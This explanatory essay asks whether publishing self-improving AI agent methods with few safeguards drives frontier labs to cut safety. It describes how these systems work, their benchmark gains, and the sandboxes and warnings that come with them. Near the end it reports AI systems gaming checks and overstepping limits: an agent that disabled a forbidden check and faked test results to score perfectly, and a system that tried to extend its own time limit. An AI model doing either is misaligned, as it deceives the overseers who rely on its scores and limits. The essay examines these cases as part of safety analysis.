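# Does publishing self-improving AI methods with few safeguards push companies to cut safety?

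## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

In 2025 researchers from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that writes software and rewrites its own code. It tests each new version of itself on programming problems and builds further versions on the ones that work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) described the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* and put all of its code online.

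Some people worry that when a university group or a small laboratory shows AI improving itself, and takes few precautions, large commercial developers will feel they have to match it and will take less care in doing so. This worry has little to do with what the program could do by itself. In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argued, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, that openness about source code and science could tighten the race to build advanced AI, until the leader could no longer use any safety method that took time or reduced performance without losing its lead. Nobody seems to have tested the newer claim as a whole, so the way to judge it is to examine each step separately.

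### The terms

A *self-improving AI method* is a procedure by which an AI system changes its own code, tools, prompts or weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) and keeps the changes that raise its performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its *scaffold* (the code, tools and prompts that turn a language model into an agent) but not the model itself.

*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is a loop in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI in turn, but people use the term loosely. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines it as any process in which an AI system helps modify itself, keeps the changes and continues from the revised version. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term for AI that speeds up its own research and development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human help.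 Universities have already published RSI by the broadest of these definitions, while Anthropic says RSI by its own definition does not exist yet.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, makes a more useful distinction between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside test, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the test or the process that produces the improvements. Nearly all the surveyed papers fall into the bounded category. By this definition, the Darwin Gödel Machine is also bounded, because the agent cannot change the benchmarks that score it or the rule for choosing which version to build on.

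A *safeguard* is any measure that limits harm from a system or its release, such as human approval, logging, testing or restricted access. One common safeguard is a *sandbox*, a computing environment that restricts what a program can reach. A *frontier lab* is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general AI models.

A *race to the bottom* is competition in which each party lowers its safety effort because the others do or may, leaving all with less safety than they would choose together. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe one company cutting testing to move faster and improve its expected place, which leads the others to cut too. They all finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with riskier products. The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate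 advantage, and Askell and her colleagues concede that AI may not offer one. They argue that drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not behave this way because regulation, liability and customers make a safety failure expensive for the company that causes it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, judged that AI development still lacked those pressures.

### The setting in 2026

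Frontier AI companies did not need universities to interest them in recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI is one of many AI companies pursuing it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and concedes that it does not yet know how to get all the way to RSI safely. Anthropic is handing a growing share of its development work to its own model, Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that RSI is starting to happen across the industry and that developers must slow down. Elon Musk has sounded keener: ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) quotes him on humans gradually dropping out of the loop at his company xAI. And 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*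 (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. A university paper on self-improvement therefore reaches companies that are already pursuing RSI and warning about it.

### Ideas, code and weights

A researcher can publish an idea, working code or model weights. An idea is a description good enough for a skilled reader to rebuild the method. Code is the method ready to run, and weights are the trained model itself. A diagram in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) plots openness against the skill others need to reproduce a capability, which is high for a bare description and much lower for source code, trained models and tutorials. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that nobody can recall weights after release and that users can strip out the safety measures.

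The claim about self-improving methods concerns ideas and code, and Zhang and colleagues released no model. Their agents sent requests over the internet to commercial models, whose owners could still refuse service. The separation between method and model is not quite complete, because anyone can connect a published scaffold to a model whose weights are public, and then no provider can refuse service.

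For a frontier lab, the idea probably matters more than the code, because its engineers can write their own version from a good description. A small company behind the frontier saves effort by downloading the code. Researchers are also least inclined to hold back ideas. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found that respondents thought authors should almost always share their results and a detailed description of their methods.

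### Five links, and how to test them

Spelled out, the claim runs like this:

1. Researchers publish self-improving methods with few safeguards.
2. Companies learn something from them that they lacked, or feel obliged to match them.
3. This narrows the leader's lead, or lowers the standard of care that the industry accepts.
4. Companies then spend less on safety than they otherwise would.
5. Without the publication, they would have spent more.

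All five conditions have to hold. If each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, which is a generous assumption, the claim has about a one-in-three chance of being true.

**Few safeguards.** This is the easiest link to check, because the papers and code are public. Readers can see whether the program starts in a sandbox by default, asks a person before it applies a change, and keeps a record. But "few" needs a standard of comparison. A coding agent that can touch only its own files needs less protection than an agent with free access to a frontier lab's training cluster. If most releases have controls in proportion to what the program can reach, the claim fails at this first step. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes under time limits and kept a traceable history of every change, so the example that opens this discussion is not especially careless.

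A company learns from a publication if its engineers adopt a mechanism they did not already have. Good evidence would be a technical report or staff member crediting the paper, or a product gaining a feature that first appeared in it. The link is weaker if the company already had something as good, and there are reasons to suspect that it often did. Zhang and colleagues say their system still fell short of the best closed-source agents on SWE-bench, one of its two coding benchmarks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) says in its introduction that it is unclear how well such loops work at making frontier AI research itself more efficient.

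Companies may also feel obliged to match a rival even if the published method contains nothing useful. Managers or investors need only believe that the rival will use it. Internal memos would show this, but outsiders rarely see them. As Chen and colleagues point out, what happens inside the labs is visible only through what the labs choose to publish, so their silence about a paper proves little either way. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives a glimpse inside one lab. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress, and Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the ground that it might help other companies develop similar techniques. Anthropic evidently thinks this sort of knowledge is worth keeping from rivals, although in this case the knowledge was Anthropic's own and had not been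 published by a university.

Bostrom's argument is about the *capability lead*, meaning how far the most advanced developer is ahead of the next. If every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come from computing power and data, and more developers end up close to the front. He imagines a control method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a long lead can take the six months, but one with a short lead would lose first place to a less careful developer by doing so. Confirming that a given release has this effect would require seeing the gap on common tests shrink faster after it than before, with the gains going to followers who adopted the method. If everyone gains equally, the lead stays the same. A method that needs a lot of computing power might even help the leader most.

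Bostrom was also considering a broader case than one paper on coding agents. He was writing about developers who release all their relevant code and insights, and about the final stretch before superintelligence. He expected marginal increases in openness to affect the speed of AI development only modestly. His reasoning makes the link plausible, but it does not establish how large the effect of one scaffold would be.

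If the papers lowered the standard of care, the evidence would be different. A company might defend its lack of a safety control by pointing out that published work doesn't use it either, or a regulator might judge whether safeguards are adequate by academic practice. If companies set their rules without reference to the papers, this part of the claim is false.

**Less effort on safety.** Safety effort includes more than money. Askell and colleagues also count testing during development, assessing a system's social impact, and being willing to delay a release or drop a project. Shorter testing periods, weaker written commitments, or fewer controls on a company's use of its own unreleased models would support this link. Steady or rising effort would count against it, though not decisively, since a safety budget can grow every year and still fall behind the risk. Dropping a control doesn't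 always mean a company cares less about safety, since the control may not have worked.

**The publication must be the cause.** If a company loosens a safeguard a week after a striking paper on self-improvement, the timing doesn't show that the paper caused the change. Chen and colleagues' main search alone found roughly 500 papers on self-improving AI from the second quarter of 2026, more than five a day, so some such paper will have come out just before any company decision.

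A shared cause could also produce both the paper and the companies' looser safety practices. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, and according to the paper, the underlying model limits what the system can do. Stronger commercial models make academic self-improvement work better and also intensify competition between the companies. The paper and the looser practices would then appear around the same time even if neither influenced the other.

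Better evidence would be a record of the decision that lists the publication as a reason, or a comparison between similar companies, only some of which had reason to care about the method. Evidence against the claim would be a plan that predates the paper, or a record that lists a different reason. OpenAI provides an example of such a record, though for a decision to be more cautious. It paused part of its training in the summer of 2026 after its own agents had attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Based on timing alone, that decision could have been attributed to any of several hundred papers.

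### Papers and rival products

A university paper can put pressure on a company only indirectly, by equipping a competitor or persuading people that a competitor will soon be equipped, because it doesn't take away customers and revenue as a rival's product does. Insiders describe the pressure they work under as commercial. In their statement, the employees write that companies and countries cannot slow down alone, and Amodei blames commercial incentives for the race to the bottom. Neither mentions academic papers as the source. Anthropic's fear that a slowdown would let the least cautious developers catch up is more relevant to papers, since published methods might help those developers do it.

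Publication can also lead companies to improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies adopt each other's published safety techniques and copy practices that attract good staff. Amodei has an interest in this account because it is his company's founding strategy, but it relies on the same assumption as the worry about cutting safety, which is that developers respond to what others publish. Whether they strengthen or cut safety depends on what the publication contains.

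Academic and commercial work also overlap. Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026) reports that Jeff Clune, a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine, has been working on RSI since early 2026 at his own start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, which raised more than $650 million within a few months. A frontier lab that speeds up because of that company is responding to a well-funded competitor, even if some of the competitor's ideas first appeared in open papers. Publication deserves part of the blame only if the start-up needed those papers to raise the money or to build what it is building.

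## How do the published methods work, and how much do they improve?

What a company could learn from these papers depends on what the methods change and how much they improve performance. The best-known method, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is named partly after the "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. That program would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests its changes instead. Several later systems use variations of this loop of changing code and testing the result.

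### The loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. This agent is the first entry in an archive. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software engineer.
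3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on coding problems. If the child still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the program discards it.

The method keeps weak agents in the archive because a change that lowers the score can make later improvements possible. In one experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

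The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. Each agent gets a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor in the weight depends on the agent's score and rises steeply around 50 per cent. The second depends on how many working children the agent has and halves the weight after the first, so that the search doesn't spend all its time on one successful agent and its descendants. Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of being selected.

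Zhang and colleagues test each child in stages because testing uses the most resources. They start with 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. A child that can edit code at all gets 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40 per cent of the first 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140.

### One round with invented numbers

Suppose the archive holds four agents. The original, A, has two working children, B and C. B has one working child, D. The scores below are made up, but the formula is real.

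| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2 | 0.016 | 3% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 30% |
| C | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 26% |
| D | 35% | 0 | 0.182 | 40% |

D is more likely than B to be drawn as a parent, despite its lower score, because B already has a child. Suppose C is drawn anyway. Its log shows that it tried to change one line but overwrote the whole file and lost a function. The o1 model proposes a tool that replaces only a given piece of text. C adds the tool to its own code, and the result is agent E.

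E solves 5 of the first 10 tasks and 22 of the next 50, for a total of 27 out of 60, or 45 per cent. This is the best score in the archive, so E goes on to the last 140 tasks and solves 57 of them. Its final score is 84 out of 200, or 42 per cent. E enters the archive with about a 44 per cent chance of being the next parent. C's chance drops to 8 per cent because C now has a working child and a stronger competitor.

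### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the whole Polyglot benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Most of those tasks were new, and the gain was about a third smaller, which suggests that the search had partly overfitted to the 50 tasks. The SWE-bench score may be inflated for the same reason, because it also comes from tasks that guided the search.

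Cheating was also possible, because the o1 model could see the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements. The researchers checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no hard-coded answers.

The changes that helped were mostly ones a competent engineer might have made. The agents learned to view part of a file, replace a string without rewriting everything around it, make several attempts at a task, and have a model pick the best attempt.

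To find out which parts of the loop mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |

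The third row is the most informative for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement. In that version the same original agent makes every edit, so nothing improves itself, yet it achieves 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. Most of the progress came from ordinary trial and error over agent designs. Letting improved agents make the next improvements added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, which is a real contribution if it holds up. Three full runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3. The researchers report no repeat runs for SWE-bench.

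Cost may explain why. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and $22,000 in fees for the commercial models, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot, where the model was cheaper.

The researchers also tested the finished agents with other models. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent. With OpenAI's o3-mini the gain was smaller, from 23 to 33 per cent. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot scored 36.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only slightly above the original's 35.6. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot agent's changes seem more like fixes for weaknesses specific to o3-mini, the model that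 had solved the Polyglot tasks during the search.

### Hyperagents: editing the editor

People write the instructions o1 follows when it looks for improvements, and the loop cannot change them. The instructions are also about coding. This does little harm for a coding agent, since getting better at coding also makes it better at rewriting itself, but getting better at reviewing papers does not make an agent better at rewriting itself.

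*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with Meta, combines a *task agent* and a *meta agent* in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. The researchers control the tests, the underlying model and the number of rounds, and in the main experiments they also control the rule for choosing parents. The method is therefore still bounded self-refinement by the definition in Chen, Wang and Qu's survey, though the system can change more of itself than before.

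The coding experiment used Polyglot again. In a second domain, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In a third, it wrote the reward function used to teach a simulated four-legged robot to move. The table gives final scores from 0 to 1, mostly for tasks the agents had not practised on.

| Domain | Starting agent | Hyperagents | Original Darwin Gödel Machine | Same, adapted by hand | Existing tool |
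|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.084 | 0.267 | 0.307 | – | – |
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.0 | 0.590 | 0.630 |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.0 | 0.348 | 0.348 |

The jump from 0 to 0.71 in paper review overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and random guessing would get about half of these decisions right. The system's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine isn't statistically significant in either domain, so the sounder conclusion is that the system did about as well without human adaptation.

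The robot task shows some of what the hyperagents learned. They practised writing rewards that made a robot walk forward, and in the final test they had to write rewards that got its torso as high as possible. The obvious approach, rewarding height, produces a robot that stands very straight, but the hyperagents' rewards nearly always made it jump.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the more important question of whether the system had become better at improving things in general. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward tasks and gave them an unfamiliar task, writing a program to grade solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the meta agent, allowed it 50 attempts, and measured how much the best resulting grader improved on the initial one. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0.0 over five runs, compared with 0.63 for the evolved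 hyperagents. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.62, and transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.10, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which makes the edits.

That part had acquired a record of past scores and a written memory. According to one entry in the memory, an earlier agent judged papers too harshly. According to a later entry, the attempted correction went too far, and the new agent accepted 94 per cent of papers.

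This is the best evidence in any of these papers that a system can learn a transferable skill of self-improvement. But the initial grader again scored zero because its output was in the wrong format, so some of the 0.63 comes from learning the right format. The head start also faded. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, the experienced ones reached 0.64 and the ones that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience helped the system learn the new task faster, but there is little sign that it raised the final score. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

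A 100-round run on paper review and robot rewards used about 84 million tokens, the word fragments that model providers charge for. Self-modification used 33 million of these, and testing used the rest.

### Learning from more than one failure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each edit starts from a single failed task. One failure doesn't reveal much, since the agent may have a general weakness or the task may be odd. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. An agent can examine its own attempts at several tasks and look for a recurring fault, or it can study how an agent from another branch of the family tree handled a task it failed. In the second case, it works out what the other agent did better and writes its own version instead of copying the code.

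An example shows why this should help. Suppose two tasks each depend on ten parts of an agent's code, and three of those parts are shared. If the agent fails both tasks because of the same defect, the defect must be in one of the shared parts, which leaves three parts to check instead of ten. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this in a simplified mathematical model. In their simulations, the advantage disappears, as expected, when the comparisons carry no extra information about the fault.

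The real experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model with public weights, and allowed 200 test runs and 24 self-edits. They compared the Mendel Gödel Machine with HGM, an earlier successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that scores an agent partly by the success of its descendants. On 60 Polyglot tasks, HGM raised the score from 50.8 to 77.9 per cent, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 93.2 per cent. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, both started at 68.3 per cent; HGM reached 73.3 per cent and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3 per cent.

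The lead of five percentage points amounts to three tasks out of 60. The Polyglot lead is much larger, but one control experiment raises doubts about it. Without the comparison between branches, the system scored 74.6 per cent, below HGM, even though it still had the comparison across tasks that HGM lacks. Either that comparison does little by itself or the results vary a good deal between runs, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the expense kept them from doing many runs.

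Their transfer results are more convincing, because the search did not use the tasks. The agent evolved on Polyglot rose from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent on part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bug reports, while HGM's agent fell to 13.3 per cent. The search had used a small, cheap model, but when the researchers put the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the same scaffold, it solved 96.9 per cent of the full Polyglot benchmark.

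### Rewriting the documentation

*SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to something narrower. The agent rewrites its notes on a particular piece of software, while the model and the agent's program stay the same. The notes describe in plain language what each function does. The agent tries to rebuild the code from the notes alone, runs tests, and uses the failures to clarify whatever the notes left vague.

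Functions depend on each other, so improving the notes for one can break another. SpecForge deals with this in three ways. It corrects a function's notes only after the notes for the functions it calls are correct. It keeps several sets of notes that are good at different things, instead of only the best set. It also tries corrections based on different selections of the failed tests, because some failures are misleading. The first way matters most. Without it, the share of functions that the agent could rebuild correctly dropped by 18.6 percentage points.

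With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent correctly rebuilt 94.9 per cent of the 247 functions, classes and methods in the benchmark. The best earlier method reached 90.4 per cent with the same model, and SpecForge's average lead across five models was 5.7 points. The notes also helped in a test of translation from Python to Java, where GPT-4o got 39.7 per cent of the functions right from the source code alone and 76.2 per cent when it also had the notes.

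Cheng and colleagues describe the procedure for updating the notes as fixed, so SpecForge never gets better at improving itself. It learns one codebase thoroughly, which is useful to a software company but falls far short of AI that builds better AI.

### Methods that change the model

All the systems above change the scaffold around the model. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of self-improvement from the kind that updates the model's weights. Changes to a scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo, but changes to weights last and can help across many tasks. Cheng and colleagues add that a person can read a change to a scaffold line by line, but not a change to weights.

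SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is an example of the second kind. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model receives a text and writes its own study material about it, sometimes along with settings for the training. The researchers train the model on that material, test it, and use the results as a reward, so that it gradually learns to write more effective material. In one experiment, the model answered questions about a passage it could no longer see. Its accuracy was 47 per cent after training on its own material, compared with 33.5 per cent without this method. Its material also worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, a commercial model.

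SEAL also gives the model limited freedom. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, explains that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but that SEAL restricts it to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure applies. A method like this also requires control over the weights. Outsiders can try it on public models, whereas a frontier lab could try it on its best model.

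### The limit set by the frozen model

Except for SEAL and its follow-up, these systems build a scaffold around a fixed model, usually one made by a frontier lab, so all of the improvement comes from the scaffold. Better tools help a model that loses track of files or gives up after one attempt, but they help much less when the model can't understand a bug. The models that propose and write the edits are also fixed, even when a different model does the tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot runs, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits and o3-mini solved the problems. The loop can therefore improve its working methods, but the underlying models don't get better at reasoning about what to try next. Liu and colleagues similarly note that their comparisons are useful only if the model can work out from them what went wrong.

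The published scores give a rough idea of how much the model matters. The Darwin Gödel Machine ended at 50 per cent on SWE-bench after two weeks and $22,000. The Mendel Gödel Machine, using a newer model that anyone can download, scored 68.3 per cent before any self-improvement. The comparison isn't exact, because the two projects used different selections of tasks and may have started from different scaffolds, but the difference is large and in the expected direction.

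Scaffolds still matter, as the Claude results show. In the bare original scaffold, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19 per cent, no better than its predecessor's 20 per cent, but in the evolved scaffold it scored 59.5 per cent. A better model may need better tools before the improvement becomes visible. A company with a strong model and a poor scaffold would therefore gain a search procedure and a collection of sensible engineering changes from these papers. None of the scaffold papers contains a method for training a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues say that their agents could one day rewrite the code that trains the model, but they left this for future work because of the computing power and complexity involved.

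### What a reader could reproduce

A reader with programming experience could repeat most of this work, but the cost varies widely. Users of Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine need their own paid access to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a SWE-bench run would cost them roughly what the researchers paid. A hobbyist could afford the testing for the Polyglot version, which costs $5 per agent, or at most $400 for 80 agents, though the self-edits cost extra. Neither version is likely to reproduce the original run exactly, because the models' answers vary from one run to the next and companies withdraw old models.

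Anyone who wants a better scaffold can study or copy published results, which is much cheaper than running a self-improving system. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper prints the code changes that led to its best agents, and the Hyperagents release includes the experiment logs and the finished grader for Olympiad problems. On the full grading benchmark, that grader was right 60.1 per cent of the time, against 56.1 per cent for the existing grader it evolved from.

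Among the scaffold systems, only the Mendel Gödel Machine has public code and a public model, so only its main experiment could be repeated without an account at an AI company. Its Polyglot run took about 40 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. A home computer can't do this, but a university group or a small company can rent a machine that can. A frontier lab could run the search thousands of times with a model that nobody else has.

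## What safeguards come with the papers and the code?

A self-improving system puts the research group's own machines and data at risk while the experiment runs. Once the group publishes the code, the machines of anyone who downloads it are also at risk, along with whatever the program can reach from there. The group's precautions don't automatically carry over to the release. For example, a sandbox on a university's computers doesn't protect a user who runs the same program without one.

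### Precautions during the experiments

The table compares the precautions that researchers describe for four systems. A dash means no statement found.

| Safeguard | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Mendel Gödel Machine | SpecForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandbox | Containers with a restricted workspace | Containers; host files are read-only | – |
| Network access | Limited | No general outside access | None | – |
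| Resource limits | Time and resource limits | Time, memory and computing limits | Fixed number of tests and edits | Fixed number of rounds |
| Human oversight | Monitoring, but no approval of changes | Throughout the experiments | – | None inside the loop |
| Released logs | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Licence or access limits | None in the README | Non-commercial licence, by one report | – | Permissive licences for the benchmark |
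| Advice to people who reuse the code | Warning about untrusted code; keep the sandbox | Warning about untrusted code | Keep the isolation; review safety before wider use | People must still verify and oversee |

The three systems that rewrite code all ran in containers, a common kind of sandbox. Zhang and colleagues also confined the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes to the agent's own Python code and never used the evolved agents in real software projects. For Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues withheld the final test tasks from the agents. They acknowledge that this stops agents from seeing the answers but not from gaming the tasks they practise on.

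Liu and colleagues set the strictest network limits, giving their containers no connection at all. This was probably easier for them because they used a model with public weights, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine needs to connect to OpenAI and Anthropic. They write that they followed the safety protocol of earlier systems of this kind, so in this small part of the field, one group's careful practice did set the standard for the next.

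People monitored the agents' performance and reviewed code changes, but nobody had to approve a change before the program tried it. Zhang and colleagues list human oversight among their precautions, and Sakana AI also mentions human supervision on its web page about the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. In an appendix to the paper, however, Zhang and colleagues write that the program evaluates its changes "without any human intervention". Requiring approval would have been feasible, since the program produced 80 new agents in two weeks, or about six a day.

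Another safeguard is part of the design. In the main Hyperagents experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the tests and the selection rule fixed, partly for safety, though they would like to lift this restriction eventually. In a side experiment, they let the agents rewrite the selection rule, starting from random choice. The average score reached 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the rule the researchers wrote. The differences could be due to chance, but so far there is no sign that the restriction lowers performance.

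### What a user gets

In the ethics statement of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues promised to leave out any component that grants elevated access to a system, and to provide default sandboxing, guardrails and clear documentation of intended use. They partly kept these promises in the README, the page of instructions that accompanies the code. There they tell users to set up Docker, a common program for running containers, and link to the logs of the original experiments. They also warn that the program runs untrusted code written by a model, which "may still behave destructively". Anyone who uses the repository accepts the risk. The README mentions no other guardrail and has no section on intended use.

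The Hyperagents README has the same warning, according to a third-party guide to the code on Mintlify, a software documentation platform. The guide itself contains much more practical advice. It recommends using a separate machine with no sensitive data, capping memory and processor use, reading every code change before the next round begins, and starting with no more than five rounds. It lists making network requests among the things that badly behaved code could still do from inside the container.

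Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, describe containers that had enforced memory limits and no general access to outside networks. If the guide is right about the released code, a user who accepts the default settings has less protection than the researchers had. The user may also have nobody watching the run.

Licences don't make up for missing safeguards. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports that Hyperagents has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use without a separate agreement. This could keep the code out of a company's product, but it doesn't require anyone to use a sandbox. The licence also covers only the code, so it would hardly matter to a frontier lab that wants the idea.

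Liu and colleagues give the clearest warning about reuse. They call for a new safety review before anyone gives an evolved agent access to live systems, outside services or storage beyond the container, because a bad change could spread in ways that are hard to trace or reverse. They also warn that removing the isolation would make the system more useful for writing malicious software. They cannot prevent this, because anyone can delete the isolation from open code, so the safety of a release depends on its users.

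"Few safeguards" therefore fits the releases, which offer a container, a warning and sometimes the logs, but it doesn't describe most of the experiments well. Those safeguards are probably enough for an agent that edits its own files and solves programming exercises. Zhang and colleagues are confident that the Darwin Gödel Machine was never unsafe, but they think scaled-up versions could be. In the Hyperagents paper they add that sandboxes and controlled tests may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as such systems improve. A frontier lab running the method on its best model would face that problem, and the published safeguards weren't designed for it.

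### The conference checklist

Conferences could in principle demand more. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to discuss its possible effects on society, good and bad. According to *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), a study of those discussions, the organisers later replaced the separate section with a checklist because authors wanted more guidance and flexibility.

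In the NeurIPS checklist for SpecForge, the system that rewrites its notes on a piece of software, Cheng and colleagues answered "not applicable" under "Safeguards." Their reason, "The paper poses no such risks," is the form's own definition of that answer. The item covers only data and models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models and image generators, and Cheng and colleagues released neither a language model nor an image generator. The answer therefore fits the form, though it sounds complacent for a paper with "recursive self-improvement" in its title.

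According to an appendix, better coding agents could make it easier to produce software for harmful purposes, and people still have to verify the results. The appendix also describes SpecForge's self-improvement as limited by design.

The form is weak because none of its 16 items specifically covers a program that rewrites itself or runs code that no person has read. The closest is the guidance on broader impacts, which suggests monitoring how a system learns from feedback over time as one possible precaution. A group could release a self-improving agent with no sandbox and truthfully give the same answer about safeguards as Cheng and colleagues did.

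### Are these papers typical?

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on self-improving AI describe safeguards, and research on machine learning as a whole doesn't help much. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) analyzes hundreds of the statements that NeurIPS required in 2020, including what researchers wrote about harms and ways to reduce them. Because the statements were required, the analysis can't show how many researchers would have written about them by choice. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey based on 683 papers, covers monitoring, containment and recovery. It shows that researchers are studying the problem, but not that the people who build these systems take precautions.

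Four papers are too few to represent the 1,250 that Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed, and they aren't four independent cases, because two have the same lead author and a third follows the safety protocol of earlier work. Other designs may also need different precautions. For example, Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, and that probably leaves less opportunity to test a change before the agent relies on it. The hundreds of papers that appear every quarter could easily include a much less careful one, and one might be enough to worry people.

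### Cheating inside a sandbox

A sandbox limits the damage a program can do, but it doesn't stop the program from cheating on its tests. Zhang and colleagues found that the model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote out results for tests it had never run. They asked the system to fix this and scored each new agent from 0 to 2. One agent reached 1.67 with a genuine but partial fix. Another disabled the check, although its instructions forbade this, and reached a perfect 2 after only two changes. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents because cheating was more common when they could see it.

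Sakana AI had run into something similar in 2024, when its system The AI Scientist, which runs experiments and writes papers about them, tried to extend its own time limit.

Sakana AI says the Darwin Gödel Machine's record of every change made the cheating easy to catch. That safeguard works only if somebody reads the record. A person can review 80 agents, but a company running thousands would need another way to find any that cheated. Zhang and colleagues warn in the Hyperagents paper that self-modifying systems could change far faster than people can audit them.

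### When old scores keep unsafe programs running

A change that is harmless when the program adopts it can also become unsafe later. A different team (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using small programs that control permissions.

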